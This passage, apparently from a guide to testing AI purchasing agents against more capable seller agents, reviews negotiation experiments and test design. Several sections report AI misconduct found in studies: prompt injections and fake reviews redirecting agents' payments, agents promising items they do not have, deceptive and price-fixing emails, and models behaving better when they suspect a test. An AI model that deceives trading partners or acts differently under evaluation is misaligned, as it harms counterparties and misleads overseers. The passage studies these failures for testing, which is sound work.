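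The ratings are in chips per game, so a model rated one chip higher than another should finish one chip ahead of it on average. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56. The other ten models were between +0.64 and −0.55.

These ratings sometimes order models differently from the index. Google's Gemma 4 31B is about three points below Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Epoch AI's index, but its GENSTRAT rating is half a chip higher. It also beat Flash-Lite by an average of 0.45 chips over 720 pairs of deals. A tester who relied on the index would have called the better player the weaker agent.

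A rating earned against language models might not apply to other kinds of opponent. To check this, three of the models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and a program played them. When five models could read the strategy they were facing, each extra chip of rating came with 1.10 extra chips of margin (95% interval 0.76 to 1.41). When three models faced strategies they could not read, the figure was 0.92 (0.24 to 1.58). Both estimates are close to one, the value expected if the ratings apply fully to these opponents. But the purchasing agent can't read the seller's instructions, so the second estimate is the relevant one, and its interval is too wide to show more than that higher-rated models probably do better.

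Reading the opponent's strategy was worth 0.72 chips a game on the same deals, almost as much as the rating gap between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. A seller that learns the purchasing agent's instructions could therefore gain about as much as it would from using a much better model.

Changing the thinking budget made less difference than changing the model. Shadarevian and colleagues had four models play identical deals against the same opponents, once with a low thinking budget and once with a high one. All four won more chips with the high budget, but the gains ranged from 0.06 to 0.53 chips a game, and only the largest, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was statistically significant. That gain was measured from 30 comparisons in three games. GPT-5.4 gained 0.19 chips, while its rating differs from Gemma 4 31B's by 0.59. These findings are consistent with Liang and Xu's result for reasoning effort in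 GPT-5.2. A tester who wants a large gap in skill at dealing with other agents will probably have to change the model, not just its thinking budget.

Skill at the betting games seems to extend to bargaining. Ten models played six further games, including a market and a negotiation over a contract with four issues, in which each side knew only its own values. The models' overall ranking across the six games had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their GENSTRAT ratings (1 would mean the same order) and 0.72 with their LMArena scores. In the negotiation alone, the correlation between earnings and GENSTRAT ratings was 0.82. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worse than walking away, a mistake that would worry a purchasing agent's principal. LMArena reflects people's taste in chat answers, so Epoch AI's index might have predicted the results better, but Shadarevian and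 colleagues did not test it.

The gap also depends on how complicated the game is. The top and bottom models were 1.8 chips apart on the one-third of the 50 games where the best move depended least on how the rest of the deal would unfold, and 5.0 chips apart on the one-third where it depended most. Some of this difference arises because the more complicated games have higher stakes. When Shadarevian and colleagues adjusted for stakes, the spread on the eight hardest games fell from 1.7 to 1.35 times the spread on all 50. On the easiest games, the best models have no room left to improve. Five frontier models broke even against perfect play on the 27 games that the researchers could solve. A tester who rates agents by having them haggle over a single price may therefore find almost no gap between two models that would be far apart in a negotiation over price, delivery and penalties.

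### What to report

A tester should report the gap on a general scale and on one specific to the task, each with its uncertainty. On the general scale, Epoch AI's September data give 90% intervals of 140.0 to 144.5 for Haiku 4.5 and 148.0 to 152.7 for Opus 4.5. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the handicap is between about 4.5 and 11 points. That is four to nine months of progress at 14 points a year, or two to five months at 28 points a year. The tester should also give the date of the index data.

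For the task-specific scale, the tester can have the full-strength and weakened agents bargain with the same sellers on identical orders, and report the average difference in what they pay. The orders should be as complicated as the firm's real ones and should not appear in the main test. Measuring a small handicap takes many bargains. With 94 comparisons, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's gain from extra thinking ran from 0.00 to 0.36 chips, and halving its width would take about four times as many. Precision matters because errors in measuring the gap tend to make any later curve of attack success against the gap look flatter than it is.

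If the weakened agent is nine points lower on the index but bargains as well as before, the tester has not created the gap the firm worries about. The firm could not then take low losses in the main test as reassurance about next year's sellers, and the tester should choose a different handicap.

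## Running the pairings: design, controls and results from agent markets

Once the tester has a handicap that opens a measurable gap, the weakened purchasing agent can start bargaining. If it only meets strong sellers, the tester will have a list of prices but won't know how much the firm lost, because that depends on what the full-strength agent would have paid for the same chairs. So the test needs a grid of pairings, with a row for each strength of purchasing agent and a column for each strength of seller's agent.

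### The grid

Liang and Xu used the smallest useful grid of pairings. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained as both buyer and seller, against each other and against copies of themselves, 240 times per pairing. Each cell shows the buyer's average share of the joint gain.

| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini buys | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 buys | 52.3% | 37.9% |

In the right-hand column, weakening the buyer from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5-mini costs it 2.7 percentage points against the equal-strength baseline.

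The top row gives a different estimate. GPT-5-mini is always the buyer there, and its share falls by 6.7 points when the seller improves from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2. This comparison is closer to what the firm will face, since its agent will stay the same while sellers improve, but it covers a lower level of capability. The two estimates differ because evenly matched pairs don't all split the gain in the same way here (41.9% against 37.9%). A tester who ran only the pairings with GPT-5.2 as the seller would find only the smaller loss.

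In the remaining pairing, GPT-5-mini sells to GPT-5.2 and keeps 47.7% of the gain, compared with 62.1% when GPT-5.2 sells to itself. The same handicap therefore lowers a seller's share by 14.4 points, over five times as much as it lowers a buyer's.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a much larger grid. Nine models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, with 50 products and five budgets per pairing. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average discount from the retail price differed by only 2.6 points between the best and worst buyers, but when it was the buyer, the discount differed by up to 14.9 points between sellers. GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator of the nine, so the contrast may be smaller with a better partner. A firm that uses the same model to buy and sell should still test both roles, because a small loss in one doesn't imply a small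 loss in the other.

Pairing agents of more than two strengths also shows whether losses rise steadily with the gap. Zhu and colleagues ran a tournament between six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and then paired each size with DeepSeek-R1. Larger models generally got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers. All six Qwen models are far weaker than today's best models, and each step down in size may bring the side effects of using a smaller model.

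### Keeping everything else the same

Every cell of the grid should use the same orders, chairs, production costs, spending limits and instructions. Small differences in the instructions can affect the results more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's gain would shrink with every extra round. In the pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, changing those rates moved the buyer's share from about 26% to about 67%, a far larger effect than any change of model in the grid. If a tester tunes the prompt for only one of the models, the results will mostly reflect the prompt.

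This is harder in a market with many traders, where every deal changes what is left to buy. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) solved the problem by copying whole markets. They ran three simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days and saved the result. Each test started from a fresh copy, so every model inherited the same half-finished deals. For another seven days, the model under test ran the same 20 agents, with their existing goods and trading histories, while the original model ran the other 80. However, the researchers ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, so one lucky week could affect a result.

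The tester should also randomize the order in which agents speak, so that none gains an advantage by replying faster. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for customers deal with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Small models usually reply faster than large ones, so a tester who weakens one of several competing sellers by giving it a smaller model may instead help it win more business.

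When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A comparison of those two models would therefore depend heavily on how many sellers the tester included.

With invented orders, a tester can give every order to every agent. Real people have only one set of belongings to sell, but assigning their agents at random removes the risk that the people with the best goods also choose the best models.

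### Project Deal

Anthropic used random assignment in Project Deal, which it ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026. The participants were 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. The software picked agents at random to act, so a faster model gained nothing from its speed.

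Four copies of the market ran in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus 4.5 or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants didn't know which market was real until they had finished a survey about all four.

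People with Opus completed 2.07 more deals on average than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant took part in about five deals, counting both purchases and sales. The estimate compares each person's own results across the two mixed markets, so it doesn't depend on who had the better goods.

Opus also got better prices. Anthropic estimated how the price of the same item changed with the models involved, using the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, differences of 12 to 13% of the average price of $20.05. These estimates are imprecise, since Anthropic's significance tests imply 95% intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for the seller and $0.50 to $4.40 for the buyer. The most striking case was a broken folding bicycle, which the same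 person sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

The blogger dgallitelli, working from the experiment's technical appendix, gives the average price for each combination of models, with the number of deals in brackets.

| | Opus 4.5 buys | Haiku 4.5 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 sells | $18.63 (115) | $24.18 (93) |
| Haiku 4.5 sells | $18.84 (104) | $19.69 (52) |

An Opus seller received $24.18 on average from a Haiku buyer and $18.63 from an Opus buyer. The $5.55 difference does not isolate the cost of the emulated gap, because the agents chose what to trade and the goods differed between pairings. Haiku buyers could raise the average by choosing more expensive items, without overpaying for any of them. The estimate based on repeated items is $2.45, less than half as large.

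That estimate could be too low, because it assumes that a weak buyer loses the same amount to any seller, and Haiku may lose more against Opus than against another Haiku. It could also be too high because, as Anthropic points out, Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities. A test with fixed orders avoids both problems, since every buyer has to buy the same chairs and the tester can compare the cells directly.

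Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. The survey also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. These people were trading odds and ends that have no standard price, whereas a firm that buys chairs every month might notice a 12% increase, especially if it asks several suppliers for quotes.

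Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or on the prices they paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic adjusted for that, the advantage shrank to about $1, which was not significant either. Participants chose these instructions themselves, so the comparison wasn't randomized. Still, the result suggests that a firm can't make up for a weak agent just by telling it to be tough. Other instructions may help more, as Liang and Xu's figures on delay show.

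### What Project Deal says about future partners

Anthropic wanted to know what happens when some people have better agents than others, but the experiment also works as a test with an emulated gap. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 equals six to eight months of progress on Epoch AI's index. Under the equal-gap assumption, someone who kept using Opus 4.5 after December 2025 would have paid about $2.45 more for a $20 item by the summer of 2026 when the seller had one of the newest agents, and would have missed about two deals in a week of trading.

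That forecast may not apply directly to the purchasing agent, because both models come from Anthropic and may share habits that limit how hard one pushes the other. When Liang and Xu paired the best models from three companies, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 points depending on which company's model was selling. So a seller's agent from another developer could do much better or much worse than Opus did, even with the same capability gap.

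The market was also friendly. The traders were colleagues, and one asked for an agent that would come across as "nice and not a haggler". Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A chair maker's agent has stronger reasons to mislead a buyer than a colleague selling a plush dog does, so losses in a commercial market could be larger. But office chairs have list prices, which even a weak buyer can compare with an offer.

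The participants were volunteers from an AI company and may have written clearer instructions than most people would. As dgallitelli notes, Anthropic did not register its analysis in advance and has not released the data. The main results come from randomly assigned models and agree with Zhu and colleagues' findings, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is much less certain.

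### Harms beyond price

The tester should decide what to count before the first bargain. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another, which makes it easy to pick a flattering measure afterwards. In Zhu and colleagues' grid, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale of any seller, but it closed so few sales that its total profit was unimpressive. For the purchasing agent, a reasonable list would be:

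| Outcome | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Money lost | The price minus what the full-strength agent pays for the same order |
| Deals missed | Orders that end without a deal although the firm's limit was above the seller's cost |
| Private information given away | Messages that reveal the firm's limit or other confidential facts |
| Instructions broken | Purchases above the limit, or of the wrong goods |
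| Whether the principal notices | Ratings of the deals by staff who don't know which model made them |

*The Automated but Risky Game* reports several of these harms. Its buyers were told not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked. Sellers then moved their offers towards the budget, even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers accepted. The newer models in the study, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, never paid more than the retail price. The tester should record leaks as well as overpayments, because a buyer that reveals its limit to a weak seller may start losing money only when sellers improve.

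Buyers also bargained less when they had more to spend. Average discounts differed by almost nine points between the budgets that produced the largest and smallest discounts. Other buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the negotiation hit the 30-round limit. This was most common among weaker models with low budgets. Walking away is often the right response in that situation, so the tester needs to include some orders on which no good deal is possible.

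Weak sellers lost money as well. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.9% of negotiations, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Liang and Xu instructed their agents to refuse any contract on which they expected to lose money. When each model bargained with itself, 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models still ended in such a contract, compared with 0.6% for mid-sized models and none for the best models. Nearly all of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which reasons before it answers. A tester who weakens the purchasing agent to that level will find a fault that the full-strength agent may not have.

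A completed deal can hide harm to other traders. Wang and colleagues checked every listing and promise against a record of who owned each item and its condition. Even with ordinary instructions, all five models they tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from sales of goods the agents never had. A measure based only on the principal's income would count that as an improvement. The tester should record harm to outsiders separately, since it can lead to complaints or lawsuits against the principal.

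Wang and colleagues also record how far each failure gets: an agent considers it, attempts it, reaches another trader with it, that trader acts on it, and it takes full effect. In a test of capability gaps, these stages help separate the agent's mistake from the partner's use of it. Suppose the weakened purchasing agent reveals its limit in 20% of bargains whoever the seller is, but only strong sellers raise their price afterwards. The leak is then a weakness of the agent, and the extra cost depends on the seller. A stronger seller might also draw out more leaks by asking better questions, and then the leak rate would rise across the row of the grid.

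The measurements need checking too, because researchers often use a language model to read the final price from a conversation. Liang and Xu had a second model, from another company, reread 300 negotiations, and its results differed from the first model's on only one payment. A search of the whole dataset then found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had written the price of one unit instead of the total, an error that could make an order of chairs look far cheaper than it was.

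### Manipulation in an open test market

A firm can use Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's open-source test market, instead of building its own, and can add its own agents as customers or businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays. Each customer wants particular items and features, such as a plate of flautas in a restaurant with live music. The customer's gain is the value of having the whole request met, minus the price, so a customer whose purchase misses one requirement loses the price paid. The published experiments used up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

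To study manipulation, Bansal and colleagues put misleading text into the description of a business. The text contained fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or a prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent reading it. They then counted how many of three possible payments went to that business.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were nearly as resistant, although a strong prompt injection had some success against Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business, and fake awards and reviews also worked well on the two small models.

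A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, hardly ever paid any business, manipulative or not, because it tended to stop before completing a purchase. If the tester counted only payments to manipulative businesses, one of the least capable agents in the study would look like one of the safest. The tester can avoid this mistake by also counting payments when every description is honest.

These results show that some agents are much easier to manipulate than others, but they don't show the effect of a capability gap. The misleading text was the same for every target, so only one side of the pairing varied. To vary both sides, a tester could have a frontier model and a weaker model each write the descriptions and answer customers' questions, then measure how much more the frontier model gains from each customer's agent. The agents in these experiments also didn't learn from one deal to the next, whereas a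 real seller could keep using whatever tricks worked.

### How many bargains to run

The best way to compare two agents is to give them the same orders and analyse the difference in price on each one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of pairs this requires. In its simplest form it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between paired deals. The 1.96 limits the false-alarm rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size *δ*.

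Suppose the tester wants to detect a difference of $2.50, about the size of the effects in Project Deal, and assumes a standard deviation of $10. Then *n* = 7.84 × 100 / 6.25, or about 125 pairs. Detecting a difference of $1.25 would take about 500 pairs.

The assumed standard deviation of $10 is realistic for goods like those in Project Deal. In one comparison, Anthropic looked at 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average, and the reported significance level implies a standard deviation of about $9. With 44 pairs and a standard deviation of $10, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $4.20 but will often miss one of $2.50. When such a small test does find an effect, it tends to overstate it, which may be why the $3.64 difference is higher than the $2.68 from the larger set of items.

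Pairing greatly reduces the number of deals needed when the goods vary in price. If prices had a standard deviation of $20 and the two agents bought unrelated goods, each agent would need about 1,000 deals to detect the same $2.50 difference.

The 125 pairs have to be independent. Five bargains over the same chair with different budgets are related, and counting them as five separate observations makes the result look more precise than it is. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times as large as the one from the simple calculation. Offsetting an error that large would take nine times as many bargains.

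Repeating each order reduces a different source of noise, the randomness in the models' replies. Suppose 60% of the variance in the price differences comes from that randomness and the rest from differences between orders. Running each order three times with each agent would cut the number of orders needed from 125 to 75, but each agent would have to bargain 225 times rather than 125. This is worthwhile if realistic orders are hard to write and bargains are cheap to run. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, because that changes the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

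A full grid of purchasing agents at four strengths and sellers at four strengths has 16 pairings, which makes 2,000 bargains at 125 orders per pairing. The tester can run 20 or 30 orders first to estimate the standard deviation, then set the final number of orders before looking at which agent paid less.

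## Ruling out other causes of the weaker agent's losses

With enough bargains, a tester can be confident that the weakened purchasing agent pays more than the full-strength one, but won't yet know why. The weakened agent may have made mistakes that any seller would profit from, misread a seller built by another developer, or bargained from a worse position. A small loss is also hard to interpret, because a stronger seller may have an advantage it doesn't use. The tester can check each possibility by changing one thing and rerunning the same orders.

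### Mistakes that any seller would profit from

Liang and Xu found 138 loss-making contracts when each model bargained with a copy of itself, so losses like these don't require a stronger partner. In 109 of them, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. In the other 29, the seller accepted less than its costs. GPT-4o-mini produced these contracts most often, in 36% of its negotiations.

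To find out how much of the purchasing agent's loss depends on facing a capable seller, the tester can replace the seller's agent with a short program that quotes the list price, comes down by a fixed amount each round and stops at a set minimum. Suppose the weakened agent pays $20 more per order than the full-strength agent when both buy from the program, and $30 more when both buy from a frontier model. Only about $10 of the $30 loss depends on having a capable seller.

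A capable seller can also cause mistakes, for example by quoting chairs by the unit and delivery by the pallet. Those mistakes do belong to the capability gap, and they would appear as errors that the weakened agent makes against the frontier model but not against the program.

The grid of pairings allows a rougher version of the same check. If the weakened agent pays the same price however capable the seller is, its own mistakes probably caused its losses. That pattern doesn't appear in Liang and Xu's grid, where GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer fell by 6.7 percentage points when the seller improved.

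### Different ideas of what a promise means

Agents from different developers may disagree about whether a statement such as "I'll hold this price until Friday" is binding. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, found large losses that may have come from such a disagreement. They had groups of five agents play six games, each for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, told the others what it would do, and then chose what to do. The announcements weren't binding.

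The largest losses came in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. If everyone orders the cheap meal, each diner scores 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each scores 2. If only one diner orders the expensive meal, that diner scores 6.8 and the others score 1.8. A diner scores higher by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others do.

| Group | Average score of the single agent | Average score of the other four |
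|---|---|---|
| One Llama-4-Maverick, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama-4-Maverick, four Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude Opus 4.6, four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The rules would produce these averages if the four GPT or Claude agents always ordered the expensive meal, while Llama ordered the cheap one in about three rounds out of ten with GPT and half the rounds with Claude.

Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other two models treated them as cheap talk, meaning non-binding statements with no direct effect on scores. Llama's losses appeared in the first round, before any agent could have learned to exploit another. They grew when Llama announced last, after hearing the other four announcements, and its score fell to 0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude.

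However, Llama doesn't always treat announcements as true. In groups made up only of Llama agents, nearly all of them announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, and they scored 2.99 on average. Llama may simply have a habit of ordering the cheap meal, which works well in such groups but badly with other models. It is also less capable than the other two models and may have been slow to learn that the expensive meal always scores higher. A tester who used Llama as the weak agent would see it lose heavily but could not tell which of these explanations was right.

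A model ladder removes much of the problem, because models from one family are more likely to share conventions. Project Deal had this advantage because both of its models came from Anthropic. The tester can also pair models of similar capability from different developers, so that a capability gap can't explain any loss. When Claude and GPT were paired this way in the Diner's Dilemma, neither gained at the other's expense. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth they were announcing their orders truthfully.

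Conventions still matter to the firm, because the chair maker's agent may well come from another developer. The tester should therefore first measure the gap's effect within one model family, then repeat some of the orders with another developer's model as the seller. The size of the problem will depend on the type of deal. In four of the other five games, the difference in scores between the single agent and the majority never exceeded 0.45, probably because trusting an announcement in those games doesn't directly give the agent's own gain to the others.

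The tester can also remove most of the conversation, so that there is less to misread. Liang and Xu reran their negotiations with agents that could exchange only numerical offers. When GPT-5-mini bargained with itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, so the messages had been helping the seller. With Google's two larger models, the buyer's share fell. If the weakened purchasing agent loses less when it can exchange only numbers, then either persuasion or a misunderstanding in the conversation was costing it money. The tester could separate those two causes by stating in both agents' instructions exactly which statements are binding. Shi and colleagues suggest this but haven't tried it.

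### What the seller's agent is inclined to do

The weakened agent's losses depend on how the seller chooses to use its abilities. More capable agents might pick out weaker ones and deceive them. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, using Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation built by Andon Labs. Typically, four agents run competing vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. The agents are told to run a profitable business, with no instruction for or against deception.

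The researchers classified 2,583 emails from 20 simulations with 13 models. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, a proposal to fix prices, manipulation or a false statement of fact. A language model read each email without being told which models had sent and received it, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. By this standard, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. About two thirds of those contained false statements, and about a fifth concerned price-fixing or similar collusion.

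The stronger models did not single out the weaker ones. Li and colleagues ranked 12 of the models by the profit each made when running a business with no competitors. The gap in rank between sender and receiver had almost no relationship with the odds that an email was misaligned (the odds ratio was 1.04, where 1 means no relationship). A model's rank was also nearly uncorrelated with its rate of misaligned emails (the correlation was −0.07). These estimates are imprecise. When two other language models classified the emails, the 95% intervals for the odds ratio ran from 0.40 to 1.60 and from 0.58 to 2.52, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

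The analysis also counts misleading emails rather than money lost, so weaker agents might lose more from each one even if they don't receive more of them. A stronger agent can also get better terms without deceiving anyone. Haiku's traders got worse prices in Project Deal's friendly market of colleagues. In Liang and Xu's grid, GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini for an average profit of $931, compared with $680 when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 held out for 0.43 rounds longer on average, which is ordinary hard bargaining. So the purchasing firm can take little reassurance about price from the vending study.

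It does show how much a partner's honesty can vary for reasons unrelated to the capability gap. The rate of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5 to 38.1% across models, and it varied far more between models from the same developer than between developers' averages. Some models sent only a few dozen emails, which exaggerates the range, but a tester still can't assume that sellers on a model ladder are equally honest. Newer models in the arena still propose deals they don't keep. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

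An agent's circumstances were also associated with dishonesty. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Low stock was associated with 1.58 times the odds, though this relationship was weaker when other models classified the emails. If the weakened purchasing agent makes more false statements than the full-strength one, it may provoke worse treatment from the seller, and the tester could mistake this for the seller exploiting a weak agent. The tester should give the seller the same stock and finances in every pairing, and should count the purchasing agent's false statements as well as the seller's.

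The main control for propensity is to run the seller's agent twice on the same orders, first with its ordinary instructions and then with instructions to pursue its own gain by any means the rules allow. The tester has to write those rules down, since models may differ in whether they treat bluffing about another buyer as fair. Here are three results the tester might get, where the loss is how much more the weakened agent pays than the full-strength one.

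| Loss to an ordinary seller | Loss to a seller told to pursue its own gain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $32 | Ordinary bargaining causes the loss |
| $5 | $40 | The seller can exploit the weakness but normally doesn't |
| $5 | $5 | The seller can't exploit the weakness, or it ignored the instruction |

The second result should worry the firm most, because a future seller could cost it $40 an order without being any more capable than today's. For the third result, the tester needs to read some transcripts to see whether the instruction changed the seller's behaviour at all. A similar instruction raised agents' earnings in BazaarBench. But a model may also hold back because of its safety training, so the higher loss isn't necessarily the most that a seller with the same ability could inflict. Switching to a compressed or distilled seller with weaker safety training wouldn't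 reveal that maximum, because the switch would change the seller's capability too.

An instruction also can't make an accidental falsehood deliberate. Li and colleagues found 137 false claims about payments. The sender could have checked every one in its bank records, and in 73% of cases it had read those records within the previous simulated day. Reasoning summaries were available for 131 of the emails with false claims. None showed a clear intention to deceive, although such summaries can leave intentions out. A seller that misstates a delivery charge by mistake costs the firm as much as one that lies, but a more capable seller might make that mistake less often.

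### Bargaining position

An agent that loses less by waiting usually gets a better deal. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the most patient agents kept 90% of their gain with each extra round and the least patient kept 40%, so two extra rounds left them with 81% and 16%.

When the three companies' best models bargained with one another, buyers got 80.6% of the joint gain if the seller was the impatient side and 46.1% if the buyer was, a difference of about 35 percentage points. In the grid of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, swapping which model bought and which sold changed the buyer's share by about 17 points. So a weakened agent with plenty of time could do better than a full-strength agent with a deadline.

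When identical models negotiated with each other, the experiment's design explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Of that 15%, patience accounted for 90% and capability for 8%. Most of the other 85% came from things the design didn't vary systematically, including chance and which company made the model.

An agent can lose because another agent holds a more powerful position, even when the two are equally capable. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of one model share a pool of money. In each round, every agent takes some money and the remainder doubles, up to a limit of $120. If the agents take too much, the pool collapses and the game ends. When all four GPT-5 agents had equal power, the pool lasted the full 12 rounds in all five runs. Borah then made one of them a "king", who moves last and may take everything that is left. The pool collapsed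 in every run, after 3.8 rounds on average. The king's position did not always cause a collapse, though. Under a GPT-4o king, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run, because that king took little until the end.

The tester should therefore give the full-strength and weakened agents the same deadline, the same number of alternative suppliers and the same information about the seller's costs. Some handicaps can accidentally change an agent's bargaining position. An agent with a small token allowance for the whole negotiation may have to settle early, and a seller who notices can wait. The resulting loss looks like one from poor bargaining, but a larger allowance would prevent it.

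Equal conditions aren't enough if they all favour the seller. The tester can run each order in two versions, one where the firm needs the chairs by Friday and one where the chair maker has to clear its warehouse by Friday. If the weakened agent loses $30 in the first version and nothing in the second, the gap matters mainly when the firm is in a hurry. The firm can then protect itself by ordering earlier instead of paying for a better model.

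### Advantages the seller doesn't use

Game theory predicts how a patient agent and an impatient one should divide the gain from a trade. In Liang and Xu's game, a buyer much less patient than the seller should get about 13% of the gain. In negotiations between identical models, such buyers got 40%, so the sellers got about 27 percentage points less than their strong position should have given them. When the buyer was the patient side, it should have got 91% but got 71%. All nine models divided the gain more evenly than the theory predicts.

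Agents can also fail to benefit from what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, warranty, colour and delivery date. Each agent had private priorities. In some runs, the researchers gave one side a ranked summary of what the other wanted. They scored every deal for each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible outcome).

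When only the seller had the summary, its average score fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069. The seller's fall could be chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. More negotiations also failed, 22% compared with 13% when neither side had a summary. The informed agents had understood the information, and by the middle of a negotiation over 70% of the beliefs that buyers expressed about the seller's priorities were correct. A seller who knows that the buyer cares most about the warranty can offer a better one in return for a higher price, but sellers mostly used what they knew to please the buyer. Across all the runs, sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't, with an average difference of under $1,000.

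The opening price, whichever side proposed it, was a much better predictor of the final price than how much either side cared about price. If the weakened agent opens in some pairings and the seller in others, the weakened agent could easily lose because of who opened, so the same side should open in every pairing, or each side should open half the time.

Newer models may be better at using such information. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, with which Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment, both date from 2025. In GENSTRAT's card games, more recent models did win more when they could read their opponent's strategy. If today's sellers miss profit they could have made and next year's don't, a test with today's sellers will underestimate the firm's future losses, even if the emulated gap is the right size.

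A second scripted seller, written to use its advantage as fully as the tester knows how, can show how much money the weakness puts at risk. If the purchasing agent reveals that it can pay up to $1,200, the program asks for $1,200 and doesn't lower its price. Liu's scripted counterparty worked in much the same way and left the principal with nothing. If the weakened agent loses $30 an order to a frontier model and $150 to this program, a better seller could take up to $120 more without finding a new weakness. If it loses about $30 to both, the frontier model is already taking most of what a seller can gain from this weakness. The program can't flatter, mislead or argue, so a more capable seller might still find ways to take more.

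### When the seller's agent recognises the test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly suspect they are being evaluated. A seller's agent may therefore behave better in the test than in use, which would make the firm's losses look too small.

The effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

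If more capable models do react more strongly to signs of a test, the grid of pairings is biased, because the strongest sellers would behave better than usual while weaker sellers behaved normally. Losses would then rise less steeply with the capability gap than in real trading, and a forecast based on them would be too low.

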